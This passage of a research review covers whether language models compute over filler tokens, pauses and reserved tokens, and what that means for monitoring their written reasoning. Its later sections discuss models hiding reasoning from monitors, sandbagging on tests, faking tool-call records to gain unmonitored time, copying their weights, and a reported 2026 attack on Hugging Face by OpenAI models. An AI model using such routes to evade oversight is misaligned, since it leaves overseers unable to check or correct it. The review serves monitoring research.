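where λ is slightly less than 1 and b is a nearly constant vector. Shi and colleagues found that this changes the first feed-forward part, which has fewer internal values close to zero and more large ones. Digits, operators and conjunctions have an unusually high share of values near zero. The researchers suspect that these tokens become more prominent, which helps the model reason.

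To test this, they left out the slashes and pushed some of the near-zero values outward directly, by random amounts:

| Model and test | Unchanged | With slashes | With shifted values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 72.4% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 43.0% | 44.9% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 11.1% | 13.3% | 13.3% |

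Both changes improved all four scores, but this is weak evidence that they work in the same way. AIME 2024, a high school math competition, has only 30 problems, so a gain of 1.1 points averaged over repeated runs means about one more problem solved every three runs. The benefit also depends on the symbol. When Shi and colleagues picked the best length for each symbol, slashes raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 to 75.0%, while question marks lowered it to 69.6%.

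This mechanism cannot explain the gains in the previous section, where filler before the question did not help. Slashes at the end of the input reduced the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to zero because the model just repeated them. Shi and colleagues do not analyze the vectors at the filler positions, so they do not test whether models calculate there. But the first step of their explanation also applies to filler after the question, which takes attention from other tokens and adds a nearly constant vector even if it has no access to the question. A similar effect may therefore explain the masked gain in Qwen3-235B.

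### Which gains come from calculation

The strongest evidence that pretrained models use filler positions to work on the question comes from DeepSeek V3, on fact addition and systems of equations. Intermediate values appear at the filler positions, and swapping the contents of those positions with those from another problem shifts the model toward that problem's answer. Similar values appear in Kimi K2, but Brauer and colleagues tested the swap only in DeepSeek V3.

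Even in DeepSeek V3, these experiments show that the filler positions influence the answer, but they don't show how much of the accuracy gain those positions produce. The model may also use its dots on problems it could have solved without them. Masking the question from the dots would test this directly. If accuracy on the equations then fell from 61% to the 31% of an immediate answer, calculation at the dots would account for the gain, whereas if it stayed near 61%, something else would.

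The masking results show that Qwen3-235B's gain on multiplication does not depend on calculation about the question at the filler positions. The cause of the gain on counting variables is still unknown. The small gains from slashes placed before a question cannot come from such calculation.

The evidence for Claude and Gemini is indirect, because outside researchers cannot read or change their hidden vectors. Opus 4.5 gains only from filler placed after the question, but this does not establish that it processes the question at the filler positions. Qwen3-235B also gained from filler placed after the question, even when the filler positions could not attend to the question.

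## When the ability appears in large models, and attempts to train it

The small 3SUM models learned to use dots only from demonstrations that Pfau and colleagues built for the purpose, but many large models benefit from filler without being given such demonstrations. Tests on checkpoints from training show when filler starts to help, and attempts to train models on filler show which training signals are enough.

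### Small models on multiple-choice questions

Size is an obvious candidate for the difference, but Jang and colleagues found their largest gain in their smallest model. In September 2025 they tested open models with 1.7 to 32 billion weights on the exam questions of MMLU and the school science questions of ARC-Challenge. Before the word "Answer:" they inserted 16 or more copies of a single token. They tried six kinds: spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes and a special padding token. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion weights, gained up to 12.4 points. With 64 spaces, the results were:

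| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 40.6% → 43.9% | 42.7% → 53.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.0% → 57.0% | 74.9% → 73.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.0% → 67.0% | 78.6% → 80.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.7% → 78.2% | 92.2% → 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.5% → 82.7% | 95.2% → 95.1% |

Jang and colleagues conclude that smaller models benefit more because they have less capacity of their own. The table supports this only in part, since Gemma 3 4B lost accuracy on both tests while Llama 3.1, which is twice as large, gained about two points. The 12.4-point gain is the best result from dozens of combinations of token, length and test, so it probably overstates the typical gain. But a rise of ten points on ARC's 1,172 questions is far too large to be chance. With very long filler of 2,048 spaces, Llama's accuracy on ARC fell to 25.7%, about the same as guessing.

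SmolLM2's gain probably does not come from calculation, since most ARC questions require a fact or a short inference, and filler cannot supply missing knowledge. The gain may instead come from how the answers are scored. The researchers count the option letter with the highest probability after "Answer:" as the model's answer. A small model may recognize the right option but fail to connect it with its letter, or may favor one letter whatever the question is. If filler weakens either tendency, the score rises without any extra computation on the question. The prompts also contained no solved examples, and the effects of filler on Qwen3-235B were much more erratic without them.

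Another of their experiments, on math problems, shows how much the format matters. Accuracy dropped sharply when the filler came after "Answer:" instead of before it, even though the number of extra positions was the same. A model that has just read a long row of spaces tends to predict another space. These math prompts also included written solution steps, so the experiment does not test whether filler can replace those steps. Changing the order of the answer options or adding solved examples would show how much of SmolLM2's gain on ARC depends on the format.

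### Successive versions of one model

The Allen Institute for AI has published versions of its OLMo 2 model, with 13 billion weights, from throughout its training. Jang and colleagues gave these versions the ARC questions with and without 64 line breaks:

| Stage of training | Length | Effect of filler on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, stage 1 | About 5 trillion tokens | Lower |
| Pretraining, stage 2 | About 300 billion tokens | Lower at first, then slightly higher from the middle or later |
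| Instruction tuning | 14 saved versions | About one point higher throughout |

Filler tokens began to help only near the end of pretraining. Jang and colleagues infer that a model needs varied data and a certain level of language ability before it can use the extra positions.

One point on ARC is about 12 questions. The gain appears in all 14 versions from instruction tuning, but these are nearly the same model answering the same questions, so they are much weaker evidence than 14 independent results.

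Most of the change over time could also have a simpler cause, which is that the model learned to ignore the block of empty lines. Filler made the model worse for most of pretraining and later stopped doing so. Only the last point of the change, which puts filler ahead of the immediate answer, suggests that the model benefits from the lines. The second stage also uses different training text, so the timing does not show whether the amount of text or its content made the difference. Systems of equations, on which filler nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy, would be a better test if a 13-billion-weight model can solve enough of them.

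### Rewarding correct answers

A model that did more of its computation over filler tokens could answer faster, because hardware processes the tokens of a prompt in parallel but generates written steps one at a time. Baherwani and colleagues used reinforcement learning to try to strengthen Qwen3-235B's ability to use filler, which helps the model only in some settings. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the more successful ones more likely.

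Each prompt contained ten solved examples with various kinds of filler. The model then wrote filler of its own choice, followed by "Answer:" and a number. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the number was exactly right and 0 otherwise. At each step, the model made 32 attempts at each of 32 problems, and the weight of an attempt in training was

(reward − average reward) / average reward,

where the average is over the 32 attempts at the same problem. If 4 of the 32 are right, each correct attempt has a weight of 7 and each wrong one a weight of −1. If 16 are right, the weights are 1 and −1. Success therefore counts for more on problems that the model rarely solves.

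On four-digit multiplication, the model settled on NATO alphabet words, colors and fruits within about 30 steps. On nested arithmetic, its choice of sequences was still shifting late in training. It also produced sequences that were not on the list it had received, such as cities and shapes.

These preferences may be a side effect of training rather than a sign that the model learned which filler is useful. Baherwani and colleagues applied the weights only to the tokens from "Answer:" onward, so training made correct answers more likely after a given filler but did not directly reward the model for choosing that filler. The choice of filler changed because the same model parameters produce both filler and answers. In a 114-step multiplication run, the NATO alphabet raised accuracy by 2.9 points before training and lowered it by 1.7 points afterward.

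The same run raised the model's accuracy without filler or examples from 42.0% to 66.5%. To find out whether the trained model also benefited from filler, the researchers tested it on 10,000 problems:

| Condition after training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.19% |
| Random numbers written by the model | 73.30% |
| Random numbers inserted by the researchers | 73.62% |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Given the margin of error, the larger one is compatible with a gain of at most about 1.7 points. The model had improved at multiplication just as much without filler as with it.

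On multiplication, writing filler instead of answering immediately raised the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts by only 1.07 percentage points, and it hardly changed the accuracy of single attempts. Baherwani and colleagues speculate that the model explores several candidate answers at once while writing the filler. They also acknowledge that greater variety between attempts would be enough to explain the result, and such variety is likely when the model writes different filler each time.

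Like the final answers in the dots-only training on 3SUM, the reward does not indicate what the model should compute at each filler position. The model can also earn the reward without using the filler, by getting better at calculating the answer in one pass.

### Finetuning on text with filler

Baherwani and colleagues also tried supervised finetuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given examples. They used filler that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for arithmetic problems, either a count to 100 or a row of ellipses. The training covered either the whole output or only the answer, and used either all the problems or only those that Opus had solved with filler. In every configuration, Qwen3-235B got better at the problems but did no better with filler than without. This is unsurprising, because any useful computation Opus does during the filler happens in its hidden vectors, and a count to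 100 looks the same whatever the model computed while writing it.

An informal experiment from January 2026 used ordinary text instead of problems and answers, so that every word provided a training signal. The experimenter wrote every token twice, turning "The quick brown" into "The The quick quick brown brown". This gave each model one extra position before it had to predict the next word. The experimenter trained and scored the models only on the real tokens, because the copies are trivial to predict. Scores were in bits per character, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

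Without finetuning, doubling the text made predictions much worse. The experimenter finetuned four base models (pretrained but not instruction-tuned) on doubled text similar to their original training data. Finetuning the same models on normal text, as a control, left their scores steady. The models trained on doubled text rarely did better than the originals did on normal text. Only a DeepSeek model, one of the two larger ones, showed a marginal improvement.

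The finetuning changed only a small set of added weights, and full training might have worked better. The scores seemed to level off, but a reader pointed out that this happens in any run whose learning rate shrinks on a schedule. Averaging the scores over all words may also have hidden a benefit, because extra computation probably helps with only a few words in a news article. One copy per word is also a small addition, because the model can already use its computation from every earlier word.

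The weak result for doubled text resembles the mixed results that Goyal and colleagues had when they added pause tokens only in finetuning instead of from pretraining onward. Even when finetuning with pauses helps, the model may not be computing over them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics*, finetuned Qwen3-1.7B on solutions to math problems and on code, with the same number of pauses in different places. The table shows average scores on several tests:

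| Where the pauses were in training | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4% | 65.2% |
| Between question and answer | 50.5% | 66.6% |
| Between reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9% | 67.7% |

Pauses in the usual place for filler slightly lowered the math score and slightly raised the code score. Pauses between steps raised both scores, but Kim and colleagues attribute this to training rather than to extra computation when the model answers. Finetuning normally overwrites some of what a model has already learned, and the pauses seem to reduce this loss. The researchers first saw this in a small transformer that learned one set of number sequences and then another. With pauses in the second phase, it learned the new sequences as well as without them, and its error on the old ones was about a quarter as large.

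The math result is fragile because about 2.0 of the 2.5 points gained come from the model solving four more problems on AMC23, a 40-problem contest. But pauses between steps raised the average math score of all six models tested.

### Reserved tokens that the model chooses

Finetuning has been much more successful when the model can choose its tokens. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, added 64 new tokens to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write up to 128 of them before its response. They call the method Abstract Chain-of-Thought. The new tokens mean nothing at first, so the model learns to use them from written reasoning:

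1. The training text contains a question, written reasoning, a row of reserved tokens and the answer. The reserved tokens can attend to the written reasoning, but the answer cannot. Anything useful in the reasoning can therefore reach the answer only through the reserved tokens. In the first round these tokens are random, and in later rounds the model chooses them.
2. The model chooses reserved tokens from the question alone, then trains to produce them and the correct answer.
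3. After three rounds of both steps, reinforcement learning favors reserved tokens and responses that another model rates highly.

The results for Qwen3-8B on the competition problems of MATH-500 were:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| Before any of this training | 82.4% | 1,205 |
| Finetuning with pause tokens | 78.6% | 142 |
| Staged removal of written steps | 88.6% | 169 |
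| Reserved tokens, reinforcement learning only | 82.0% | 118 |
| Reserved tokens, all three steps | 90.8% | 144 |
| Written reasoning, with reinforcement learning | 92.6% | 1,671 |

The full method came within two points of written reasoning with less than a tenth of the tokens. Reinforcement learning alone was not enough, so most of the improvement came from learning from written reasoning. The original model wrote over a thousand tokens of explanation, so the lower score with pause tokens shows that pauses were a poor replacement for that text, not that they are harmful.

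On AIME 2025, which has harder problems, the model wrote an average of 3,438 tokens. At most 128 of these can have been reserved tokens, so the model must have done much of its reasoning in the words of its response.

Ramji and colleagues describe the reserved tokens as a kind of filler, but unlike a fixed row of dots, these tokens can carry information about the problem. For example, when following slips from box to box, a model with a reserved token for each box could write the token for box 7 and continue from there, as it would after writing "box 7" in words. Tokens that the model chooses therefore add depth as well as width. A choice among 64 tokens can record up to 6 bits, and a sequence of 128 such choices can record up to 768 bits.

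Two tests suggest that the trained models use this possibility. When Ramji and colleagues shuffled the reserved tokens before the model responded, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 90.6% to 82.8%. Performance also improved as the vocabulary of reserved tokens grew from one, which amounts to a row of dots, to 64. Shuffling may have hurt accuracy partly because the shuffled sequences were unfamiliar to the model. Replacing the tokens with an unshuffled sequence from another problem would be a cleaner test.

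### Why models gain without being trained to

The training experiments give some indirect support to Pfau and colleagues' idea that models could learn to use filler from parallelizable demonstrations in ordinary text. If training on problems, filler and answers is not enough to teach the skill, models may need richer supervision, most likely from pretraining text. In OLMo 2, the change also occurred during pretraining. But none of these experiments varied the pretraining text, so they do not show that parallelizable demonstrations were responsible.

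The evidence that larger models gain more from filler is mixed. Goyal and colleagues saw gains on eight tasks with a model of a billion weights and on six with a model of 130 million, and they suggest that a smaller model may lack the capacity to carry out many different computations. DeepSeek V3, with 671 billion weights, and Kimi K2, with a trillion, both gain from filler, but the Qwen 3 model with 480 billion weights in *Reading Between the Dots* gained little. Larger models also tend to be newer and trained on more and different text, so comparing released models cannot isolate the effect of size. A model probably has to be good enough to carry out the individual steps, but beyond that, size alone predicts little. Training to reason in writing does not seem to be necessary, since DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 gain without reinforcement learning for it.

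Alternatively, large models may have spare capacity at every position and need no separate skill for filler. A transformer applies the same weights at every position, and a model reading ordinary text already retrieves and combines facts at many of them. It could continue this work at the dots after a question. The DeepSeek V3 results fit this explanation well, since the model's computation over filler looks like an ordinary pass spread over more positions and begins before the first dot. Spare capacity would also explain why almost any filler works for Opus 4.5, and why filler began to help OLMo 2 at about the time it stopped hurting performance.

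This explanation would largely resolve the puzzle, because large models would be solving an easier problem than the 3SUM models did. A 3SUM model has to assign dozens of different sums to identical dots, while a model that adds two atomic numbers needs only a few positions for lookups it can already do. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, counting to 30 gave Opus 4.5 most of its gain on arithmetic, which also suggests that it does not need to divide the work among many positions. But spare capacity does not explain why some capable models gain nothing on tasks where others gain ten points. Testing large models on 3SUM would help show whether they can learn to divide up the work as the small models did. They would have learned this if their accuracy kept rising until there was about one dot per pair of tuples.

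## What filler computation can hide from a reader of the output

Developers and outside evaluators check language models partly by reading the reasoning the models write. In *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, says that after several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. Work a model does at filler positions leaves no such record. A row of dots looks the same whether the model used it to add two atomic numbers or to work out something its developer would want to know about.

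Pfau and colleagues raised this concern in 2024, when off-the-shelf models still seemed to gain nothing from filler. They warned of "unauditable, hidden computations" and pointed out that the most common methods for making models behave well evaluate only the tokens a model produces. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their responses and run automated searches for prompts that lead to harmful responses, but neither method can assess computation that the response doesn't show.

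Filler could also be ordinary text. Pfau and colleagues note that any text that takes little computation to produce leaves spare capacity in the hidden vectors, so repeating the question could serve the same purpose as dots. A monitoring program can easily flag 300 dots, but not the ordinary wording of a reply. However, the few stock phrases that Sachan tried in 2023 did poorly as filler.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why written reasoning can reveal misbehavior. A model may be unable to do a task without writing out its steps, or it may merely tend to write them out. The first is the better safeguard, because a tendency can disappear with further training. In an ordinary transformer, any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps has to pass through written tokens, so a task that requires one leaves some trace in the text. Korbak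 and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage or a model copying its own weights to another computer, probably require this much reasoning, but they call it an open question. They warn that for easier tasks, a harmless-looking chain of thought is not strong evidence of safety.

Filler weakens the first safeguard. If a model fails a problem when it answers immediately but solves it after 300 dots, it doesn't need to write out its reasoning to solve it.

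### Can filler support long hidden reasoning?

A blogger argued in December 2025 that the dot experiments are evidence against long hidden reasoning. Filler adds width but not depth, so a model cannot use a row of dots to keep checking and revising a plan indefinitely. The blogger also doubted that models would learn a general way of using filler by accident, since Pfau and colleagues needed purpose-built demonstrations and extra positional information to teach a single problem.

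The doubt about whether models would learn to use filler is now less justified, because many off-the-shelf models gain from it without such demonstrations. The point about depth still holds for ordinary transformers, but it limits hidden reasoning less than it may seem to.

A single pass through a model's layers can contain several dependent steps. DeepSeek V3 has about 60 layers, and some models have more than 100. Filler may help a model use its layers more efficiently. Suppose each step of a task takes six layers at a single position, but only three if the model can spread parts of the step over several filler dots. A 60-layer model could then fit 20 steps into one pass instead of 10, without any added layers.

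A model could also replace some serial work with parallel guesses. Suppose a task has eight steps, each of which takes one layer and needs the result of the step before, and the fourth step always produces a digit from 0 to 9. Without filler, the model needs eight layers. With ten dots, it can start on the fifth step before it knows the result of the fourth:

1. Each dot assumes a different digit and carries out steps five to eight from there. At the same time, the answer position carries out steps one to four.
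2. After four layers, the answer position holds the true digit.
3. In the fifth layer, attention copies the final result from the dot that assumed this digit.

The model finishes in five layers instead of eight and discards nine of its ten guesses. But if the fourth step can produce any number from 0 to 9,999, the same shortcut takes 10,000 dots. Guessing therefore works only when few intermediate results are possible, which is unlikely for an open-ended plan. It is also unclear whether language models guess this way. The values that Brauer and colleagues decoded from DeepSeek V3 appeared in the usual order from layer to layer, which looks more like an ordinary pass than a set of guesses.

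How much this matters depends on how many hidden steps a harmful action takes. Deliberately giving a wrong answer on a test may take very few. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post from September 2026, adds that a model trying to escape oversight could spread its planning over more than one pass. It could first find a way to fake the record of its tool calls, then use the faked calls to get more unmonitored time to think. The post's author doubts that twice the depth of GPT-4 is enough for this, but thinks ten or twenty times might be.

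### How much filler adds

In most tests, filler adds a few points of accuracy or nothing, and the 30-point gain on systems of equations in *Reading Between the Dots* is unusually large. Written reasoning helps much more. It let Opus 4.5 answer nearly all of Greenblatt's chained questions, while Gemini 3 Pro with filler answered only about a third of the three-step ones.

Monitoring depends on how much a model can do without writing out its reasoning, and filler contributes only part of that. Immediate answers have improved far more from one model to the next than filler has improved them in any single model. GPT-5.2 solved about a quarter of the nested arithmetic problems with or without filler, while GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them immediately.

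### GPT-6 Astra and depth within a pass

The largest recent increase in hidden reasoning happened without filler. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could, including tasks that require an immediate numerical answer. OpenAI considers this a problem for monitoring because it leaves only the model's actions to inspect.

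In the system card, the UK AI Security Institute estimates how long people need for the competition math problems that a model solves half the time without a chain of thought. The estimate is 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data.

Other researchers ran Astra on 37 sets of problems. It solved at least 98% of the problems in ten of the sets, which left too few hard tasks for a reliable estimate, so the researchers added ten imaginary sets of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. They believe the true figure is between eight minutes and an hour, but this range depends heavily on that assumption.

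The chained questions from September 2026 are less likely to have been in Astra's training data, because the tester made up many of them for the purpose. In one group, the model has to count the letters in the surname of an inventor who gave his name to the airport of a capital on the Danube, then name the element with that atomic number. The tester started the chain of clues at different points and instructed the models not to reason:

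| The question starts from | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |

Astra does better as the chain gets shorter, as we would expect if it works through the links internally. The interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 attempts per model. The tester estimates that Astra can follow at most about four or five links when some of the facts are obscure, and Sol about two or three. A model may sometimes guess the answer without following every link.

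The tester suggests that Astra's looped layers explain the difference. Because the same layers run several times on each token, a fact retrieved late in one run is available at the start of the next, when the layers that store related facts run again. The model can also pass a whole vector between runs, which can hold far more information than a written token. Looping adds depth within a pass rather than adding positions as filler does.

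OpenAI has said little about the design, and the system card's training section does not describe the architecture. According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping so that the model's reasoning stays legible, and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki promised more details later. Pachocki also wrote that the "depth of the computation graph" in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses from this that Astra runs its loop three or four times.

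A twofold difference in depth could still matter. The same post cites an estimate from open models that 1.3 times as many layers doubles the length of tasks a model can do without writing. At that rate, twice as many layers would make the tasks about six times as long, while the institute's figures for Astra and Sol differ by a factor of about nine. But the estimate is uncertain, running the same layers again probably helps less than adding new ones, and OpenAI has not said how Astra's depth compares with Sol's.

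OpenAI's researchers give a different explanation. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, writes that better pretraining has made models much smarter even when they do not reason in words. Gizmodo reports that Tomek Korbak, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, also attributed Astra's lower monitorability to greater intelligence rather than to changes in architecture. The tester who wrote the chained questions objects that this does not explain how a model could retrieve more facts in a row. In the system card, OpenAI says it is "quite confident" that architecture is not responsible for Astra's greater control over what it writes in its chain of thought, but that statement does not cover Astra's ability to do without one.

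Astra and Sol probably differ in both training and architecture, so comparing them cannot settle the question. Running the same model with different numbers of loops would be a better test, but only OpenAI can run it.

### When filler could add depth

In quick tests by the researchers who used the 37 sets of problems, Astra also gained from filler on competition math. It scored 77.1% when answering immediately. Counting to 100 after the question added 9.5 points to that score, and counting to 500 added 12.4. But on a test of strategic scheming with numerical answers, counting to 10 lowered its score by 14.2 points. On chains of up to ten lookups in a given table of links, it scored 100% without filler, so filler could not raise its score. The gain on competition math suggests that extra positions can help even a model with strong immediate answers.

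In some looped models, filler could also add depth, meaning a longer chain of dependent steps. Extra tokens add little depth if attention in each run of the loop reads only the keys and values that the same run stored at earlier tokens. But Huginn, a looped research model from 2025, has a memory-saving mode in which later runs overwrite what earlier runs stored. The first run at a new token can then read the result of a late run at the previous token, so the chain can grow with every token, even if all the tokens are dots. Korbak and colleagues' main reason for trusting the text is that long chains of reasoning have to pass through it, and in such a model that would no longer be true.

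OpenAI has not said publicly how Astra stores these values, and there is no direct evidence that it works this way. The person who raised the possibility tested Astra on long sequences of simple calculations, and it handled sequences about three times as long as the other OpenAI models could. Other changes to the model could also explain this difference.

### Looking inside instead of reading the text

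Computation that leaves no trace in the output may still be visible in the hidden vectors. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer and colleagues decoded most of the intermediate values at filler positions. They conclude that how well a model can be monitored depends on all of its computation, not just on the text.

These results come from favorable conditions, because the researchers chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name, such as a number or a city. A goal or an intention to deceive may not correspond to any single word. Brauer and colleagues suggest that a capable interpreter might infer an intention from related words, but they did not test this.

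The models also were not under pressure to hide their computation. A model under pressure to evade monitoring might use filler that helps it do so, or produce hidden vectors that resemble those for ordinary text. It is unknown whether decoding would still work on such a model.

The method also requires access to every layer's hidden vectors. The companies that run Claude, Gemini and GPT have this access, but most outside researchers do not, so they cannot check whether the method works on these models. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors trained on a model's internals, and expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

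Developers can also train models to write more informative reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that such training improved monitorability in models where it had deteriorated and in models where it had not. The paper distinguishes three problems: the chain of thought may lack the relevant information, the information may be hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion even when the information is clear. Filler is an extreme case of the first problem, because a fixed row of dots gives a monitor no information beyond what is in the prompt. Training could make a model more likely to write out its reasoning instead of relying on filler, but it cannot make the dots informative. It is unclear whether the improvement would survive further training, especially as models get better at working without a chain of thought.
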